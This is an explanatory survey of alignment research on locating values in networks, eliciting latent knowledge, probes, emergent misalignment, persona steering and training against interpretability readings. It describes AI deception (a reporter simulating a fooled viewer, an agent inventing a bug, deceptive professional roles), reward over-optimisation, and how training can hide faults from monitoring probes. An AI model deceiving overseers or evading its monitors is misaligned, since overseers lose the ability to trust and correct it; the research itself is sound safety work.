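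His argument needs two things to happen:

1. Pre-training gives the network a simple internal representation of human values. He put this at about 70%.
2. Later training on human feedback leads the system to use that representation. He put this at 10% to 20%, given the first.

Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, and he estimated about 10% overall. He later narrowed the first claim, becoming more confident (85% or above) that the things people value are natural abstractions but leaving open whether values themselves are. The narrower claim is less useful to developers, because an assistant could have clear concepts of health, appointments and friends without representing how much each matters to anyone.

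The second step is less likely because feedback is only a proxy for what people want, and a system that learns the proxy exactly will pursue the proxy. Wentworth hoped that noisy feedback would prevent this. Suppose two rules fit an email assistant's feedback, "the message matters to the person" and "the rater will approve", and the rules disagree about one message in 100. The labels follow the raters' approval, apart from random errors. Suppose also that the learner initially treats the first rule as a million times likelier because the network already has a concept for it. If 20% of the labels are errors, each disagreement multiplies the odds in favour of the approval rule by about 2.3 on average, so about 1,700 labels overcome the first rule's advantage. If 40% are errors, it takes about 17,000 labels.

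The feedback therefore has to be good enough to point to the concept of values but too poor to reveal how the raters work. Wentworth warned that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. The head start for values is also doubtful, because human writing is full of approval and disapproval, and the network may already have a concept of those too. He thought the most likely failure was that people would select a system because it looked as if it worked. Nothing in the scenario would detect this. He thought the main obstacle was identifying the representation of values inside the network, so better interpretability tools and better theory would both make success more likely.

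### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed connecting the concept to the system's planning by hand. He assumed that the system has a concept of whatever developers want it to aim for, and that it plans with a general-purpose search, a process that can look for ways to reach any target it receives. Developers would then:

1. find the concept,
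2. find the search process,
3. set the search process's target to the concept.

This would remove the problem of inner alignment, since developers would set the learned goal directly instead of hoping that training produces it. They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in a model's internal terms than "human values", and that developers would probably have to build the target from several concepts. They might also have to reset the target repeatedly during training, so that a half-formed search doesn't become dangerous first.

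The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is a small-scale example of retargeting. Setting one activation often sent the mouse to a chosen place, but other parts of the network still tracked the real cheese. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) raises the possibility that a language model's concept of values is too vague to serve as a target.

Critics doubted that trained systems would contain a search that developers could retarget. In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter pointed out that a system limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. If it compares only ten, most of the work is coming up with those ten, and the methods that produce them may suit only the old goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb about which moves win. Someone could change its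 target to keeping as many pawns as possible, but the rules of thumb would no longer help.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He added that people take on new objectives all the time, and listed a colleague's tasks, which ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas. The commenter accepted that a system could be built this way but still expected real ones to depend more on their training tasks. The evidence from the networks described in earlier sections favours the commenter. The CoinRun agent's critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, but the actor went through the wall, so changing the critic's target might not have redirected the actor.

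### The pointers problem

Even with a perfect search, developers need to know what the target refers to. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that people care about things they cannot see. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out. People care about friends and happiness, which are parts of their own picture of the world, rather than about the positions of molecules.

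In the mathematics of choice, a person picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

average of *u*(*X*), given *a*, according to the person's own model of the world

*X* stands for the latent variables in that model, which a person infers but doesn't directly observe. An assistant could hide bad news to raise the person's estimate of *u* without raising *u* itself. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when its pictures include mass graves, and the AI concludes that they want killings kept out of the news.

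The assistant should therefore raise *u*(*X*) itself, but *X* is defined only inside the person's model. If the assistant plans with that model, it will share the person's mistakes about the world. If it plans with its own, more accurate model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to *X*. An extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, since an accurate model contains no ghosts.

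A person's choices can't determine what the counterpart should be, because they show only how the person values things they believe their actions affect. They don't show how the person values the happiness of strangers they can't affect. This ambiguity remains even if the person is perfectly rational, so it adds to the problems Armstrong and Mindermann found with inferring values from the choices of irrational people.

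### When the picture of the world changes

The same difficulty arises when an agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as separate objects, so the goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

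He proposed translating each new state into old ones and carrying the values over:

new value of *s* = sum over old states *o* of φ(*o* | *s*) × old value of *o*

φ(*o* | *s*) is the share of the new state *s* that corresponds to the old state *o*. A program looks for a φ, and a translation in the other direction, that let each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five places. The best translation his program found is nearly exact except in the middle. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the old third place:

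| New place | Old place | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end is easy to carry over because the agent can recognise it in both models. The third place in the old model has no exact match in the new one, and the program's answer of 4 is only one reasonable reading of the goal. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also needs both models written out in full, and nobody can write out a person's model that way. Soares's 2016 problem of ontology identification is the same problem, but with a person's examples in place of the old model.

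### The diamond and the camera

Developers may not need to translate values if a system could answer plain questions about what will happen, because people could then judge the results themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get such answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A network called the predictor takes in the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to videos they like. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor can get it right only if its internals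 somehow represent the tampering. The aim is to make the predictor report the tampering.

The obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases they can understand and hope it also answers honestly in cases they can't. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

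| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft (training) | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a faked picture | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which nobody can label reliably. More training cases of the first two kinds would not help, because both reporters have the same loss on all of them. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the simulator has a lower loss because it predicts the mistake.

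Christiano and colleagues proposed fixes and then looked for cases where each would fail. One person could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the true labels. That would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who thinks of every trick a person could invent. AI assistants could teach people more about the vault, but the predictor might still learn things that neither the people nor their assistants knew. If people instead adopted the predictor's picture of the world, that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, which is the problem de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

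Christiano and colleagues also considered judging the reporter by its complexity as well as its answers. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks. But the translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, which may take a longer translation as the predictor gets more complicated, so with a large enough predictor the simulator could be the simpler of the two. These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but they don't measure how often it would. Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that works in the worst case because they feared that one that works on present systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people.

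Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model, and truthful if it is correct. For a capable enough agent with enough information the two coincide, so rewarding true answers looks promising. They then proved two results about agents that do as well as possible on the training objective:

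- If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the simulator.

The second result is only about what may happen, so it doesn't make honesty unlikely. A learning method could happen to favour honest agents, but their behaviour in training can't guarantee honesty. The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This assumption sets aside the pointers problem, so the real situation is harder than the one in the proof. The theorems don't rule out methods that choose between agents by their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback.

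### Probes for truth

One such method appeared in 2022, when Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. An ordinary linear probe for truth needs labels, and people can't label the cases they don't understand. Burns and colleagues used the logic of truth instead. Of the two claims "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is not there", exactly one is true. If *p* is a probe's output for the first claim and *q* its output for the second, training minimises:

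(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first term makes the outputs add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

Truth passes this test, but so does "a person watching would believe this", since a sensible viewer also accepts one claim and rejects the other. Researchers looking for the direct translator could therefore find the human simulator. A perfectly consistent probe that swaps true and false also scores as well as a correct one, so someone has to decide which end of its scale means "true". Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) raised empirical and conceptual objections to probes for belief. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, acknowledges that nobody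 has a surefire way to find out what a model believes and notes that most researchers simply ask the model.

### Moral concepts in language models

Unlike facts, values have no consistency rule that picks them out, so researchers have relied on labelled examples. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five concerns from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave 14 models about 200 short scenarios for each concern. To get a direction for care, they subtracted the average activation for the contrasting scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

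Half of the models had only been pre-trained. In all seven of these, the directions separated the labelled posts from comparison posts for all five concerns, which supports Wentworth's view that prediction alone produces such concepts. But the separation was often slight, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even though Yu and colleagues measured it at whichever layer gave the largest gap. Post-training then changed the concepts in different ways, strengthening the direction for care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and weakening all five directions in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. A developer who located a concept before post-training would therefore have to locate it again afterwards.

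When Yu and colleagues added a direction to a model's activations, the model's answers to a questionnaire about the matching concern rose steadily as they added it more strongly, and subtracting it lowered them. This held for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Adding a few sparse autoencoder features instead usually worked at least as well. The experiment shows that the directions affect what models say about morality, but a model that answers a questionnaire differently may still behave as before. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated rankings had no detectable effect on how hard they worked.

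La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, came closer to studying conduct by having eight small models make choices. In one example, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by accident and can return all, half or none of it. The model first reads about something good, bad or neutral that Alex once did, unrelated to the money. The researchers computed a direction from the average difference in activations between good and neutral histories, then added it to the model's activations while it read a neutral history.

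| Effect on the chance of the most moral choice | Largest change, same strength for every model | Largest change, strength chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction | +17.1 points | +22.4 points |
| Subtracting the direction | −16.4 points | −25.6 points |

Both figures for the shared strength come from Gemma 2 models. At that strength, the effect was as intended and statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests, and in seven of the eight models adding the direction did more than putting a good history in the prompt. La Cava and Tagarelli also built a direction from pleasant events unrelated to morality. It had a weaker effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, so pleasantness alone does not explain the moral direction's effect. The effects were uneven. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the direction multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage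 points. On a different set of moral stories, the same directions worked both ways in five of the eight models.

In seven of the eight models, the layer the researchers chose for steering was not the layer where the moral history was easiest to read. This matters for retargeting because a developer who finds the clearest representation of a value may have found a poor place to change the model's choices. In both studies, the researchers pushed activations along a direction while the model answered. They did not locate a planning process or give it a new target.

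### Whose approval, and how much pressure

These studies can't rule out that a model trained on text has learned what people say about values instead of what they value. The model that plays Alex may be predicting what a character with a good record would do next in a story, and a questionnaire invites the answer a respectable person would give. In the test materials, what is right and what most people would call right are nearly always the same, so a model with either concept would pass.

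Defenders can reply that a model needs both concepts to predict well. A novel in which a hypocrite deceives the whole village makes sense only to a reader who distinguishes what is right from what the village approves of. If a model represents the two separately, researchers could find them by using cases in which they differ. For the email assistant, they might compare an untidy inbox that contains the clinic's notice with a tidy one without it, and look for a direction along which the first scores higher even when the person in the story is pleased with the second. This would work only where people can tell the difference themselves. In cases too complicated for any human to judge, the researchers would again face the problem of the two reporters.

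A concept that is good enough to recognise ordinary cases may also fail as a target. A 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* argues that an approximate account of values is almost never good enough for a system that optimises it hard. A planner that searches millions of possibilities for the one its concept rates highest will tend to find one that the concept overrates, just as policies trained against reward models find answers that those models overrate. Even a perfect model of human judgement would select options that look good to people but may not be good.

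Wentworth accepts much of this. He wrote that retargeting isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, but that it suits moderately capable systems. In *Alignment By Default* he still argued that a system with a basically correct concept would be safer than one that had learned an approximation by inverse reinforcement learning. People could use the first system to help design its successor, whereas a system that only tries to look good would design one better at looking good. That advantage depends on knowing the concept is correct, and he conceded that nobody would know for sure.

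An error does less harm if the assistant has a more modest target, such as "what this person intends". The assistant can still misunderstand the person, and "intends" still refers to something in the person's picture of the world. But most people intend to remain able to correct their assistant, so an assistant with a roughly correct concept of intent would have a reason to keep the clinic's notice where the person could find it and to ask before archiving the next one.

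## Using readings of the internals during training

When La Cava and Tagarelli steered small models towards more moral choices, the change lasted only as long as the steering did. A lasting change has to be in the parameters, so developers have to use what they know about the internals during training. They can do this in four ways:

- choose or remove training data according to its effect on the internals
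- steer the activations while the model trains
- make a reading part of the reward
- train a faculty that interpretability research has revealed

Rewarding a model for a favourable reading is the most disputed of these, because it can make the reading useless as evidence.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work responds to emergent misalignment, a failure in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For example, it gave illegal advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The rate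 of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain this. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the same answers didn't make the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learned from the intention the examples implied. As in the mazes with red doors, the data fitted two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users".

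Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied what GPT-4o learns more broadly when it is fine-tuned on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most on 44 test questions and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them.

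Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character and its other habits.

### Choosing or removing training data

A developer who knows of such a feature can use it to check a dataset. The developer fine-tunes a trial copy of the model on the data and measures how much the feature's activation rises. If it rises sharply, the developer looks for the examples responsible, removes them and trains again.

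Wang and colleagues tested the measuring step on datasets of 6,000 answers, mixing good and bad ones. The model's behaviour became misaligned when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% (300 bad answers), when the misalignment score was still 0%. The reading gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test, but the researchers knew which feature to watch because other models had already misbehaved openly. A developer looking for an unknown fault would have a harder task. When the researchers ranked features by their change on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but a developer would have had to recognise its importance.

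Watching only for features that rise would also miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most and found several that, when reactivated, made misaligned models behave well again.

Inspecting the training examples does not replace checking the trial model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though a person reading them would have found nothing to remove.

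Further training on good data can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels. A fault caused by brief fine-tuning is also probably easier to reverse than one that developed over a model's whole training.

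### Steering during training

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract one from just a description of the trait. The program uses the description to obtain answers with and without the trait, then takes the difference between their average activations, as Yu and colleagues did for moral concerns, to get the vector *v*.

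Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, used these vectors in two ways. One is to subtract *v* whenever the model answers. The other, preventative steering, is to add *v* only during fine-tuning.

Steering a model towards a fault during training can help prevent it, because the parameters then have less of the fault to learn. As a simplified example, suppose the training data contains flattering answers, and producing them takes a strength of 5 along *v*. Without steering, training changes the parameters until they supply all 5. If the steering supplies 4, the parameters need to supply just 1, and only that 1 remains when the developer removes the steering.

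Chen and a colleague had recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also left safety unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which means stating false things as fact. Without steering, the models' scores for the trait they had been taught were between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores after the strongest steering, and how often harmful requests from a test called HarmBench succeeded:

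| Trait and model | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Steering reduced every trait, but usually only partly. The hallucination vector increased refusals of harmful requests far more than it reduced hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and it may mostly have reversed an effect of the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more willing to comply. With the sycophancy vector, the results depended on the test. For Qwen 14B, the HarmBench result didn't change, but compliance with the unsafe requests in a second test rose from 42% to 59%.

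Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. The large differences show that a vector named after one trait can also affect another. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering got stronger, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects.

### A reading as part of the reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less. Unlike a linear probe on a single activation, these probes combine information from several tokens. Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive, but a model's activations often contain a good estimate of whether a claim is true. The method has three steps:

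1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates the probability that each is false.
2. If that probability is high, the program asks the policy to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A further probe estimates how likely it is that the retraction or correction dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance.

Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Using Gemini to give the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800. The probes also picked up information in Gemma's internals that Gemma could not express in writing. When the researchers sampled 256 possible responses to each suspected error, the response the probes scored highest resolved the error nearly 15 percentage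 points more often than the one Gemma rated highest in its written grades.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but much of that reduction came from running the probes alongside the policy after training. The policy's own answers accounted for 10 percentage points. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting errors, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the policy was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The policy on its own made almost exactly as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded these results, so any consistent mistake it made would affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

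During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. Changes to the policy's own activations could not reach the probes, so the policy could raise its reward only by writing something different. The probes therefore worked much like an ordinary reward model, with the same risk of over-optimisation. Prasad and colleagues found that, over their 360 training steps, the policy learned to correct errors more easily than to exploit the probes. They acknowledge that this might change with more training.

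### Training on ethical reflections

Work on the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, suggested a training method that doesn't require readings of the model's internals in the reward. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the idea: if a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if asked to reflect should also change how it reasons when nobody asks.

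To test this, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks and stopped each at a random point. The researchers then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and the same model wrote a reflection guided by twenty principles from Claude's constitution. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They never trained it on continuing the task.

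They tested the model without asking it to reflect. In the first test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to summarise its progress. In the second, instructions for a professional role contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Scores run from 0 for full honesty to 1 for clear deception. The researchers also repeated the tests after removing the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection:

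| Model | Invented bug | Same, directions removed | Deceptive role | Same, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For the invented bug, removing the directions reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the benefit depended on them. For the deceptive roles, removing the directions also made the untrained model more deceptive, so the gap fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, and most of that improvement must have come from something else.

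The second test is better evidence of generalisation because it is less like the training. In the first, the model is asked for a progress summary after inventing a bug, which is similar to being interrupted and asked to reflect, and some of the training tasks had stopped just after the model did something wrong. In the second, a professional answers a client's innocent question. A developer could use the same method on an email assistant by stopping it just before it archives a message and training it to explain what the person would want done.

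After this training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything. This alone is weak evidence of honesty, because the lens shows what a model is disposed to say and the researchers had trained the model to say such things. Stronger evidence is that the model behaved better and that removing the directions undid part of the improvement.

### Why optimising against a reading weakens it

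A reading of a model's internals is evidence of a fault as long as faulty models tend to score higher on it than sound ones. Training that penalises a high score can lower the score either by removing the fault or by changing how the score relates to the fault. Both changes earn the same reward, so the score can't show which has happened.

Using a reading to choose between finished models has a different effect from training on it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are faulty, and a reading flags 90% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. If the developer discards the 90 faulty and 45 sound models it flags, 865 models remain, of which 10 are faulty, so the share of faulty models falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The developer loses 45 sound models but knows roughly how much risk remains.

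Suppose the developer instead trains all 1,000 models until the reading flags none of them. The training may have removed every fault, or it may only have changed how the fault appears in the activations, leaving all 100 faulty models still faulty. The flag rate is zero in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to estimate how many models are faulty.

Selecting models by a reading also weakens the reading if developers do it often enough, although more slowly. If a training method always produces the fault, and each model has a 10% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one model passes in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer who keeps a model that passed and ignores the failures will be far too confident in that model.

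### The case for and against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has learned. On this view, methods such as human feedback and written principles are the training set, and interpretability is an independent check on whether they worked. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train production models on the outputs of interpretability tools. He also warns against using the same check too often to adjust a single training run.

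Others are stricter. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". It also quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls such training "the most forbidden technique" and whose rule is that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools used to analyse that process. Reflection training seems to satisfy this rule, since its training target is ordinary text, but Goodfire's probes appear to break it.

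Byrnes agrees with both warnings for language models, but thinks they might not apply to a different design. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn beliefs into reward. In Byrnes's account, that reward changes what people want without directly changing the beliefs it depends on. An AI system with separate beliefs and desires might be able to learn from readings of its beliefs in the same way. Language models don't separate the two, and Byrnes accepts that the arrangement often fails even in people.

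Researchers who want more work on such training reply that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers already reward good behaviour, even though a model can learn to look good to its judges, and nobody has shown that internals are a worse target. Some aims are also easier to express through internals, such as having a model behave well for the right reasons rather than only because it suspects a test. These researchers add that the warnings depend on interpretability already working as a test set, and nobody has a lie detector reliable enough for that.

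Defenders of such experiments think some methods are riskier than others. Training against a fixed probe may leave the information where a new probe could find it. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training is more worrying, because it could favour models that no probe can read. Using a reading to influence which of two lessons a model learns may also be safer than using it to suppress something the task rewards, because the model has an easy alternative. For instance, a model trained on insecure code can learn to write such code without learning to behave badly in general. These are guesses, and their defenders offer them as reasons to experiment on research models, not to train released models this way.

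The two sides agree more than the phrase "most forbidden technique" suggests. Amodei's advice is about high-stakes production models, and many defenders of the research would also be reluctant to use the technique on those models yet. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the knowledge gained from the research is worth the risk that companies will adopt the technique too soon.

### Keeping some readings out of training

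A developer who does train on a reading can keep others back and use them only for evaluation. In the example of the 1,000 models, suppose a second reading also flags 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, and that training against the first hasn't affected it. The share it flags is then 5% plus 85% of the share that are faulty:

| Effect of training on the first reading | Faulty models left | Flagged by the first reading | Flagged by the second reading |
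|---|---|---|---|
| Removed every fault | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Removed half | 50 | 0 | about 93 |
| Changed only the reading | 100 | 0 | 135 |

The second reading can distinguish cases that the first cannot, but only if its error rates have stayed the same, and training could change those too. Two probes fitted to the same labels at neighbouring layers would probably fail together. A probe and a search of the training data have less in common, so one is more likely to detect a fault that the other misses. Developers could estimate the new error rates by planting known faults in models and training them in the same way, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

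The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if the held-out reading flags the model. Training until the flag disappears would turn that reading into another training signal. The developer could instead discard the model, or look for the cause in its data and start again. They would then need to account for the number of attempts when judging how much evidence a pass provides.
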